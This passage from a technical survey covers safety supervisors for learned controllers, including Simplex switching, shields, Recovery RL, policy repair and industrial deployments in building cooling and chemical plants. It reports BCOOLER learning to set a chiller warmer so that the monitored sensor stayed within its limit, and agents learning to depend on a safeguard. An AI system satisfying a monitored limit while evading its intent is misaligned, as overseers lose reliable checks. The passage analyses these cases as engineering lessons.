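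The second machine was a rover that drives along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. The supervisor uses laser distance measurements, which arrive ten times a second. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the supervisor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 ms. At top speed, the rover would travel 0.3 m in that time before it began to brake. The laser caused most of the delay, since communication between the two virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 round trips.

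The designers set the rover's distances by experiment, because its wheels slip on the smooth floor and a simple braking formula would be unreliable. They kept the side distances short to avoid constant false alarms in a corridor 2 m wide. These are sufficient because the network normally can't command more than 1 m/s. Protection at the sides therefore depends partly on the learned controller, which the Simplex architecture is supposed to avoid. In one test the designers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed limit. The supervisor slowed the rover in the turns and it finished the course, but a single run is weak evidence that the supervisor would work in general.

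### When to return control

If the supervisor uses the same threshold for switching to the fallback and switching back, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The learned controller pushes the system over the threshold, the fallback brings it back, and the learned controller immediately pushes it over again. This wears out valves and motors, and the system makes little progress.

Using separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and back, a method called *hysteresis*, prevents this. The balancing pendulum switches to the fallback at an index of 1 but returns to the network only below 0.1. Because the index is quadratic, the pendulum must come back to less than a third of the distance at which the fallback took over. The simulated rover of Phan and colleagues brakes at 0.41 m from an obstacle when at top speed, and the learned controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is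 at least 0.81 m away. For the pancreas, the supervisor simulates the network for the next 10 time steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another switch. Unlike a fixed distance, this check accounts for the network's current behaviour, but it requires more computing and a reliable model.

A third method is a *dwell time*, a minimum period under one controller before the next switch. On the delivery robot it was 12.45 s, the longest time the fallback took to settle from any state in the restricted region. The robot travels about 6 m in that time at 0.5 m/s. The straight sections between corners were only 7.5 or 10 m long, so after a switch at one corner the fallback drove most of the way to the next. This largely explains why Simplex was no faster than the fallback on that track.

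Some systems let a person decide when to switch back to the learned controller. After a full stop, the corridor rover stays under the fallback controller until an operator acknowledges the stop, which makes sense if whatever caused the stop might still be present.

### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

Phan and colleagues state that the rule for switching back to the learned controller does not affect safety. This follows from their definition of the recoverable region, because every accepted action and every fallback action leaves the system inside it, however often the controllers alternate. But the system can stay within its limits without ever settling. The result doesn't apply if engineers have shown only that the fallback eventually reaches its target, because the fallback may need several uninterrupted steps to get there, and switching back too early can prevent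 it from finishing.

This can happen in a hypothetical plant with two errors, one in temperature and one in pressure. At each step, the active controller removes both existing errors but creates a new one. Controller A creates a temperature error twice as large as the old pressure error, and controller B creates a pressure error twice as large as the old temperature error.

Each controller is stable on its own. If the temperature error is 1 and the pressure error is 0, controller B turns them into 0 and 2 in its first step and removes the remaining error in its second. But if controller A takes over after B's first step, it turns the pressure error of 2 into a temperature error of 4. If B then takes over again, it turns that into a pressure error of 8. With a switch at every step, the error keeps doubling and reaches 1,024 after ten steps, because each controller is replaced after it has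 increased the error and before it can remove it. If each controller stayed in charge for at least two steps, both errors would disappear.

A similar calculation gives a sufficient dwell time for less extreme cases. Suppose that a switch can multiply some measure of the total error by at most μ, and that under either controller the measure then shrinks at a rate λ. Over a period T between switches, the measure changes by at most a factor of μe^(−λT). This factor is below 1 if

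T > ln(μ) / λ

For example, with μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the controllers must stay in charge for more than 2.8 s at a time.

This formula assumes that both controllers reduce the error, and there is usually no proof that a neural network does. In a Simplex design, the dwell time therefore gives a weaker assurance. The fallback has time to settle the system before the learned controller takes over again, but if the network destabilises the system every time, the supervisor will have to intervene every time. Retraining the network between switches, as Phan and colleagues do, may remove the cause of the instability.

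### Matching the outputs at handover

Even a single switch can disturb a plant if the two controllers' outputs are far apart. Suppose the learned controller holds a valve at 60% while the reserve PI controller's output is 20%. The valve would drop by 40 percentage points at the switch. The gap can grow before the switch because the PI controller's integral term keeps accumulating an error that its output cannot affect.

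Sha and colleagues avoid such jumps by handing over control in stages. The new controller first receives the plant's measurements and any stored information it needs. It then calculates its output, which the system monitors but does not use. The system turns the new controller on and the old one off only when this output has settled. For a PI controller, engineers can also set the integral term so that the two outputs match at the moment of the switch. If the proportional term contributes 10 points, an integral term of 50 gives the same 60% valve opening. The controller then moves the valve gradually from there.

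This works well when control returns to the learned controller, because the plant is calm and there is time to wait. In an emergency, the fallback often has to do something very different from the learned controller, and matching the outputs would delay it. If the trolley's brakes built up to full force over 0.5 s to avoid a jolt, the trolley would need about half a metre more to stop, so the supervisor would have to switch at 6.5 m instead of 7 m. Blending the two outputs during a switch also delays the fallback, so engineers must include the blend's duration when they calculate the switching point.

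## Robots that learn on real hardware while a supervisor limits exploration

The Simplex safety argument does not depend on the quality of the learned controller, so a supervisor can also protect a machine whose controller is still learning. This is useful for robots. A policy trained in a simulator often performs worse on the real robot because the floor, motors and communication delays differ from those in the simulation. More training on the robot can close this *sim-to-real gap*, but a robot trying out new movements may fall over or hit something.

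### A student and a teacher on one robot

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the SeC-Learning Machine, in which a learned controller, the *student*, trains in a simulator and then continues learning on the robot. The student adds a learned correction to a fixed model-based action, as in residual control. The fallback controller, the *teacher*, has no task except safety. A supervisor, the *coordinator*, decides which of the two acts. It uses a danger index like the balancing pendulum's, calculated from how far the robot's height, speed and other measurements are from their targets. The safe region contains all states with an index of up to 1, but the coordinator switches to the teacher at a lower threshold, which was 0.65 on a real four-legged robot. Because the index is quadratic, this is about 81% of the way from the targets to the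 edge of the safe region.

The teacher uses a linear model of the robot. Such a model is accurate only near one operating point, so the teacher keeps updating it from the latest sensor readings. It then steers towards a nearby target, set by scaling down the current deviation. With a scale of 0.25, for example, a robot that is 8 cm too low gets a target of 2 cm too low. Computing the control law takes 0.01 to 0.04 s. The teacher computes it continuously, even while the student is in control, so that its action is ready when it takes over.

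The teacher keeps control for a fixed dwell time. If its squared distance from the target shrinks to at most a fraction β of its previous value at every step, reducing it to a fraction q takes

n ≥ ln(q) / ln(β)

steps. With β at 0.8, a reduction to a tenth takes 11 steps. The four-legged robot had a dwell time of 10 steps.

The proof allows some mismatch between the model and the robot, as long as the mismatch changes only gradually from one state to the next. But the distance to the target can shrink at every step only if the mismatch is zero at the target. A steady push or a load on the robot's back would violate this condition.

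### What the student learns from an intervention

The student learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that records the state, action, reward and next state for each. While the teacher is in control, the buffer receives the teacher's action instead of the student's proposal. The student produces only a correction, so the program first subtracts the model-based part:

stored correction = teacher's action − model-based action

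Suppose the model-based action is 5, the student proposes a correction of 10, and the teacher applies an action of 2. The stored correction is −3, which would have made the student's total action equal to the teacher's.

The reward also contains information about safety. Its main term is the index that the model predicts for the next step if only the model-based action is applied, minus the actual index at that step. The student is therefore rewarded when it brings the robot closer to its targets than predicted, and penalized when it does worse.

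Phan and colleagues had little success training with replaced actions on their pendulum, where the networks still proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run. Two differences may explain why the method works better here. The student's own actions just before the switch stay in the buffer with their poor rewards, and the teacher stays in control long enough to record a whole recovery, not just one safe action.

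### Results on a cart-pole and a walking robot

Cai and colleagues first tested the design on a simulated cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart on a track. They set the friction outside the range used in the student's training to imitate the sim-to-real gap. They compared the student as first trained, a student that kept learning without a teacher, and the full design. They tested the students that kept learning after only two to five more episodes, when their policies were still poor. In the plotted runs, only the full design stayed inside the safe region.

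The second system was the real four-legged robot. Its student had trained in simulation at 0.6 m/s but now had to walk at 0.35 m/s. The limits allowed the speed to differ from the command by up to 0.35 m/s, the body height by up to 0.12 m and the heading by up to 0.2 radians, or about 11°. Learning lasted 20 episodes of 15 seconds, five minutes in all.

The policy taken straight from the simulator broke the limits, and so did one that had learned on the robot for 20 episodes without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed safe in the first episode and in the four later ones that Cai and colleagues plotted. When they switched the teacher off in the 20th episode, the student still walked safely. The robot results are individual runs and a video, which show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

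### Real-DRL: a student that starts from scratch

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), from the same group, extends the design so that the student no longer needs previous training or a built-in model-based action. The student acts only within a scaled-down copy of the safe region, and the teacher takes over at the boundary of that copy. If the robot's height may deviate by 12 cm and the scale is 0.7, the teacher takes over at a deviation of 8.4 cm. The remaining 3.6 cm allow for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

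Dangerous moments are rare in the records of a robot that mostly walks well, and random sampling would seldom select them for training. Mao and colleagues therefore keep the teacher's steps in a separate buffer and draw more of them when the robot is in danger. For a batch of L samples, the number from the teacher's buffer is

min(L, L × (ρ₁V + ρ₂), rounded up)

where V is a danger index and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings. In a batch of five with ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, an index of 0.3 gives two samples from the teacher's buffer, and an index of 1 gives five.

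The teacher can also cope with a mismatch that does not vanish at the target, provided that it stays below a known bound κ. The conditions in the paper's theorem imply that the squared distance D from the target satisfies

next D ≤ αD + (1 + 1/φ)κ

where α is below 1 and φ is a positive design setting. With α = 0.8, φ = 1 and κ = 0.01, D settles at or below 0.1 instead of zero. Doubling κ doubles this level. The guarantee holds only if the level is low enough for the robot to return to the region where the student may act. During operation, a program estimates the mismatch from sensor data and adds a compensating action if it exceeds the bound.

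Mao and colleagues tested the real robot under combinations of disturbances absent from the student's training, including kicks, side pushes, communication faults and loads of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. The robot stayed within its limits in the demonstrations. They also simulated a course with uneven ground, obstacles and unexpected ice, and tested each learned controller after 4,500 training episodes.

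| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with a stability-based reward | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| The earlier student design without a teacher | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Run-time assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Run-time assurance and Neural Simplex failed even though both have a fallback. Mao and colleagues argue that such designs wrongly assume the fallback is safe when the ground no longer matches the fallback's model. The teacher completed the course without a student, so learning improved performance more than safety on this course, cutting the robot's time by 18% and its energy use by 19%. These gains came after thousands of simulated episodes, compared with the 20 on the real robot.

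Tests on a cart-pole isolated the effect of each part of the design. A student without access to the teacher's steps learned more slowly and less steadily. A student that learned from a single buffer was less safe near the limits. In the full design, the teacher rarely had to act after the 50th of 100 episodes.

### Shields that forbid unsafe actions

A *shield* uses a model to decide which actions to forbid. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training from a specification and an *abstraction*. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about events over time. For example, a water tank must never hold less than 1 litre, and a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The abstraction is a simplified, finite-state model that must allow for everything the real system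 might do.

The algorithm treats control as a game against the environment. It starts with the states that break a rule, then adds every state from which the environment could force the system into one of them, whatever the controller does. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield forbids any action that might lead out of them.

Suppose both rules apply to one tank, and the valve drains at most 2 litres per second. Once opened, the valve can drain up to 6 litres before it is allowed to close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds less than 7. An alarm at 1 litre would come too late, because the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds.

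A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Either way, the system breaks no rules during training or use, however slowly the learner improves, as long as the abstraction is correct. If a worn valve drained 3 litres per second and the abstraction assumed a lower rate, the shield would let the learner open the valve with 7 litres in the tank, and the tank would be empty before the three seconds were over.

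Later work gives shields a larger role in learning. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy to choose both an action and the time until the next control update, while a shield overrides unsafe choices. Longer intervals reduce communication. Without the shield and its penalty during training, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 s on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 s on a quadrotor. The shield therefore improved performance as well as safety, because the policy could wait longer between updates when a backup was available.

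### Recovery RL: a learned estimate of risk

Engineers can't easily write a specification or a model for a robot that sees its surroundings through a camera. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore learn the supervisor and the fallback from data. A *task policy* pursues the goal and a *recovery policy* tries to avoid violations. A risk network estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

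risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk at the next step

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ gives less weight to violations further in the future. Suppose an arm's next movement has a 20% chance of knocking over a block, which counts as a risk of 1, and otherwise leads to a state with a risk of 0.05. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.2, the estimate exceeds it and the recovery policy acts instead.

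The method needs no model, but it needs earlier records that include violations. People can stage the violations under supervision, for example by letting the arm knock over blocks at low speed. The records don't have to include a successful run of the task. The risk network and the recovery policy then continue to learn on the robot.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, two of which involved handling objects, and on an obstacle-avoidance task with a da Vinci surgical robot adapted for research. They compared it with five earlier methods by how efficiently each traded violations for task successes. Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times more efficient than the next best method in simulation and 3 times more efficient on the physical robot. A method can score well on this measure and still commit some violations. The switch prevents violations only to the extent that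 the risk estimate is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk, and neither is certain in situations unlike those in the records.

### Policy repair: interventions as training data

*Policy repair* starts with a trained policy that is good at its task but sometimes unsafe, whereas the methods above let a policy explore. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair the trained policy with a safety controller that uses a model to predict several steps ahead. If the policy proposes an action that has no safe continuation, the safety controller replaces that action. The method requires a safety rule, at least an approximate model and access to the network's internal parameters, but not the original training data or reward.

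The simpler version runs the two controllers together, records the actions they carry out and trains the network to copy those actions, repeating this until the safety controller no longer intervenes. A second version then adjusts the recorded runs to be as close as possible to what the original policy would have done while remaining safe, and trains the network on the adjusted runs.

In the first test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill and arrive at or below a set speed. The original policy averaged 83.8 steps but arrived too fast in every plotted run. The simple repair averaged 89.3 steps and the second version 84.9, with no violations or interventions in the runs shown.

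The second test put a simulated car on a roundabout with a patch of ice. After skidding out of its lane, the car had to return within five seconds.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m |
| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
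| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

The original policy failed to return to its lane. The other three controllers returned, and the two repaired policies needed no interventions. But the simple repair had overfitted to the ice. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, that policy still steered inwards at the same point and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the other repaired policy stayed in the middle.

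Repair also saves computing time. The safety controller took 0.39 s on average to find a safe action, but the car needed a new one every 0.03 s. At 8 m/s, a real car would travel about 3 m during that calculation, whereas a simulation can be paused. The repaired network took only 0.0003 s. Without the safety controller, however, the car relies on what the network learned from a limited number of recorded runs. Zhou and colleagues collected only ten for each intermediate policy on the roundabout, all with the same patch of ice.

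### When a learner comes to rely on its safeguard

A policy can also learn to depend on interventions. If a shield corrects every reckless action without penalizing the policy, training does not discourage such actions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this with 880 simulated agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. *Run-time assurance* is an aerospace term for a supervisor that overrides unsafe actions. Earlier comparisons had often given the safe methods easier starting conditions or better-tuned settings. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these advantages, nearly all the claimed improvements disappeared.

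Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task, algorithm and safeguard, then tested each agent 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The safeguards they call *explicit* checked the state against a boundary computed in advance, while the *implicit* ones simulated the fallback from the current state. The table shows how often spacecraft trained with PPO docked successfully.

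| Task and safeguard | Penalty for interventions | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The agents' reliance on the safeguard was clearest in two dimensions with an implicit safeguard. In that setting, penalizing each intervention reduced the reliance but did not eliminate it. Reliance also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so a single successful test without the safeguard is weak evidence that an agent doesn't need it. The same caveat applies to the walking robot, whose teacher Cai and colleagues switched off for one episode.

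A high success rate can hide an agent's reliance on its safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with the explicit safeguard but no penalty, then switched the safeguard off. The agents docked almost as often as before, but they broke speed limits about 155 times per run. Agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty did so 132 times, so training with the safeguard alone had taught the policy nothing useful about the limits. When agents trained with both the safeguard and the penalty, violations fell to 1.2 per run.

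Storing the safeguard's action in place of the agent's own, as the SeC design does, worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way needed about 28 interventions in 200 steps. Without the safeguard, they kept the pendulum within its limits for only 65 steps on average, while all the other PPO agents lasted the full 200. The replacement caused no problem on the pendulum with soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer, as the algorithms in the SeC design do. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that PPO, which learns only from its current policy's actions, did not explore enough alternatives near the limits.

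Recovery RL stores the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery action taken instead. This lets the policy connect its proposal with what followed, but a smooth recovery can make a dangerous proposal look harmless. The tests without a penalty used the same kind of record, so the task policy in Recovery RL may similarly learn to rely on the recovery policy.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend an explicit Simplex switch with a penalty when training has to be safe. Agents trained with a penalty for each violation and no safeguard were at least as reliable overall, but they learned by breaking the limits, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The study did not test how large the penalty should be. An agent's reliance on the safeguard does less harm if the safeguard always stays on, as *Learning When to Act* proposes, but the machine then has no protection when the safeguard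 fails.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Alshiekh and colleagues state that a learner can avoid all undesirable states only with outside knowledge. For example, suppose two machines look identical and accept the same two commands, but the first command breaks machine A and the second breaks machine B. A learner without a model or data cannot tell the machines apart, so it must try the first command with the same probability p on both. Its first trial breaks machine A with probability p and machine B with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever the algorithm.

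The learner could avoid both commands, but then it would learn nothing about them. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. A balancing robot falls over if its motors stop, and a reactor may overheat if nobody adjusts the cooling. A learner that relies on a machine being safe at rest is therefore already using prior knowledge about that machine.

Past trials can't show that an untried action is safe without an assumption about how the effects of the two are related. Suppose a heating valve at 40% keeps a reactor at 350 kelvin, and the limit is 365. If engineers know that each further percentage point adds at most 0.5 kelvin, the learner can safely open the valve to 70%. But if the true effect is 2 kelvin per point, the same opening brings the reactor to 410. Trying small steps first helps only if the effect stays similar from one step to the next, which is another assumption.

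Every method in this section relies on prior knowledge. Recovery RL uses earlier violations, which happened under more controlled conditions, to help the learner avoid some accidents. Real-DRL's student can start from scratch because its teacher already has a model of the robot and a bound on the model's error. The program that monitors this bound can detect an unexpected patch of ice only after the robot has begun to slip, so the margin around the student's region has to be wide enough to cover those first steps.

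## Learned control in working plants: building cooling and a chemical distillation column

Engineers at working plants have already written down much of this knowledge as operating limits, control rules and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind relied on such rules when they put learned controllers in charge of cooling equipment. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa did the same with part of a distillation column. Almost all the published evidence on these systems comes from companies that built, sold or used them.

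### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced a program that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. The operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applies its settings without waiting for an operator.

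Every five minutes, the program collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies the safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The program estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
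- It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system checks it again against local limits.
- The program, which runs on remote computers, stays in constant communication with the equipment.
- Monitoring software watches continuously for breaches of the limits.
- After a breach, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
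- The site's conventional rules take over when the program leaves control.
- Operators can override the program at any time.

The developers also confined the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, which gave up some of the possible savings.

According to Gamble and Gao, cooling efficiency was 12% above the same data centres' historical performance at launch and about 30% above it nine months later. The company made these measurements itself, using the power needed per unit of cooling, which adjusts for the amount of cooling but not for the weather. The weather matters because one operator remarked that the program had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. It is also unclear from the account whether the baseline already includes the savings from the earlier recommendations. The account does not give the number of data centres, how often the local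 system rejected an action, or how often control returned to the conventional rules.

### Safeguards in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in far more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both sites have a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the indoor air. Chillers draw heat out of the water, and cooling towers release it outside.

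The conventional controller is a set of rules called the *sequence of operations* (SOO). It determines which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, such as a water temperature, which an ordinary feedback loop then maintains. The learned controller, BCOOLER, chooses the setpoints instead and leaves the feedback loops in place. It reads 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses 12 settings. Its reward is the negative of the energy used.

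The SOO is in charge until a Trane operator turns on a switch. From then on BCOOLER acts by default, under these safeguards:

- It considers only actions that satisfy 59 limits on the settings, and generates up to 100,000 such candidates at each step.
- It discards candidates that it predicts would break any of 24 limits on later measurements.
- The building management system runs its own safety checks and can change an action before passing it to the equipment.
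- Control returns automatically to the SOO if BCOOLER exceeds a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no permitted action remains.
- Either company can switch BCOOLER off by hand, after which Trane has to turn the switch on again.

The limits on settings hold with certainty, since the program can compare each number with its bounds. The limits on measurements depend on predictions. Ten neural networks make each prediction, and the standard deviation of their answers indicates the uncertainty. For an upper limit, a candidate passes only if

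average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. Adding a standard deviation of 0.3°F gives 44.8°F, so the action passes. A standard deviation of 0.8°F gives 45.3°F, so BCOOLER discards the action even though its average prediction is within the limit.

The same uncertainty guides exploration. BCOOLER normally picks the action with the lowest sum of predicted power and standard deviation. In 5% of steps it subtracts the standard deviation instead, which favours actions with less certain effects. If action A is predicted to use 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and action B 505 kW with a standard deviation of 40 kW, the sums are 510 and 545, so it picks A. On an exploratory step the differences are 490 and 465, and B becomes the more likely choice. With 288 steps in a full day, BCOOLER tries about 14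 exploratory actions a day, all of which have passed the same limits.

Unlike in Simplex, control returns automatically to the conventional controller only after BCOOLER has exceeded a limit, and Luo and colleagues did not compute a recoverable region. They say that small violations of the measurement limits were permissible. In a building, a violation usually makes the water too warm for a while, but the same design would be unsuitable for a reactor close to runaway.

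Luo and colleagues don't report how often control returned to the SOO, but it did happen. They mention steps in which conflicting limits left no action to choose, and they treated BCOOLER's removal from control as a clue that the data might be faulty. Many of the conflicts arose because facility managers had never had to write their limits as exact inequalities. Several times the SOO took actions that the limits barred BCOOLER from taking, and the engineers then relaxed those limits, so part of the supervisor's specification came from trial and error on a running plant.

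A limit also protects only what its sensor measures. In one case, the 45°F limit applied to a sensor on the main supply pipe, which read 2°F lower than the sensor inside a chiller. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the main sensor at 45°F and saved energy without breaking the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same adjustment would have made the water too warm, and a check based on that sensor would not have detected the problem.

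### What the old controller's records could not teach

The project had no accurate simulator, so training began with less than a year of records from the SOO. The SOO had rarely varied some of its settings, so the networks learned to predict from the weather, the load and other readings, and their predictions hardly depended on the actions. Accurate predictions were therefore little help in choosing between actions, as with the ordinary cost model for the polymer reactor.

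To detect this fault, Luo and colleagues worked with cooling specialists to list a few dozen relationships that the networks should reproduce. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. The average error on tests of these relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new version of the networks. The engineers also selected the inputs for each prediction by hand. The networks still failed to reproduce some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps, until the engineers trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation. The SOO had produced about ten times as much data, but BCOOLER's data was more varied because of its exploration.

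Luo and colleagues left the number of running chillers to a separate set of hand-written rules. A chiller should not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off requires predicting whether the others can carry the load for that long. The networks in the final system predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

With such a short horizon, reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from simpler predictive methods. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm reinforcement learning and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as reinforcement learning but not the data centres, for which it requires a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The comparison by Luo and colleagues supports the reinforcement learning label for the data centres but does not prove it. Both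 systems predict the results of many actions and choose the best one that the limits allow.

### A trial on alternating days

Luo and colleagues alternated the controllers daily for three months at each site, so that both operated under similar weather and demand. They left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions might still affect the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the SOO on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex, and it kept to the measurement limits about as often.

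Researchers from the companies that built the system made these measurements, but the trial's design is much stronger than a comparison with past performance. The baseline was also demanding, because the SOO had been tuned in preparation for the trial.

The percentage savings may not hold for a whole year. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices. The system also retrained every day during the trial, and engineers fixed software faults and adjusted limits, so the savings come from a controller that its developers were actively maintaining. Leaving out the hours after each handover makes the energy comparison fairer, but it also removes the period when problems from a badly managed switch would appear. The 2026 survey describes the evidence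 as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### A distillation column that people used to run

At the chemical plant, the learned controller replaced manual control by operators. Yokogawa (2022) describes a distillation column at a JSR plant in Japan that separates two substances with similar boiling points. The column needs the right level of liquid and a product within specification, and it should take as much of its heat as possible from waste heat. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither PID control nor advanced process control, which uses a model to adjust PID setpoints, could maintain the balance, so experienced operators decided how far to open the valves, day and night.

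Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The name refers to kernel functions, which estimate values by similarity to known examples. The algorithm's record in the plant is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning, but not directly for deep neural networks.

The companies tested the controller in stages. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. Engineers then checked the controller's behaviour against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Next they used live data to check whether control was stable and the product was within specification. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If the operators were still setting the valves at this stage,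 only the simulator could show how the column would respond to those instructions.

The learned controller operated the valves through the plant's existing production control system. The interlocks stayed in force, and the control system continued to operate alongside the emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The companies also planned for a malfunction of the learned controller, but they don't describe the plan. No automatic controller had managed the task before, so the obvious fallback is an operator, who may by then have spent months only watching.

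The first run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa, all the product met its standards and there was "basically" no human intervention. The company doesn't say how many interventions there were, if any.

The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, after almost a year of operation, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that the same control model still worked after modifications to the plant. The company also claims a 40% reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant.

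The two companies are the only source for that figure. They compare the controller with earlier manual operation but publish neither steam quantities nor any adjustment for weather or production, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving. They say safety improved because operators no longer had to make inputs by hand and could make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but they give no incident rates, and a year without reported problems is weak evidence about rare failures. They also don't report how often an interlock acted or an operator took over.

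Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated company page, adds that the controller operates two valves and is still in routine use. Continued use is some evidence that the controller is useful, since the plant could have gone back to manual control.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the process that removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, both acid gases, from natural gas by absorbing them in a solvent called amine. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the companies introduced the system in three phases. As in Japan, they trained the controllers in a simulator and connected them through the existing control system to keep its safety functions. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam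 and about 5% in electricity since installation. These are provisional company claims, because a detailed evaluation was still under way when the system was announced.

### Learned and established controllers on the same tasks

In these deployments, the learned controller did work that feedback loops had not been doing. In the buildings it chose setpoints for the loops to follow, and on the column it replaced manual control. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, tested whether learned controllers can also beat an established method at its own task of holding a measurement at its target. They compared four deep reinforcement learning algorithms with *linear quadratic integral* control (LQI), which uses a linear model of the system to compute the feedback that minimises

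cost = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x contains the system's state and its accumulated error, u is the control input, and the weights Q and R set how much errors count relative to control effort. All four learning algorithms received the same information as LQI and used the negative of this cost as their reward. The study did not include PID or model predictive control.

The four tasks were controlling a linear model of a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, the heading of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the altitude of a real 27-gram quadrotor. Agyei and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and reported the best version. The table compares LQI with TD3, the algorithm from the Tennessee Eastman experiments. They judged TD3 the most consistently reliable of the four algorithms. Squared error is the total over the run. Gain margin is how much more strongly than expected the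 system can respond before control becomes unstable.

| Task | Settling time, LQI / TD3 | Squared error, LQI / TD3 | Gain margin, LQI / TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 7.7 / 3.3 s | 2.00 / 1.10 | 40.0 / 2.5 dB |
| Masses and spring | 5.7 / 7.9 s | 6.04 / 8.56 | 21.2 / 2.9 dB |
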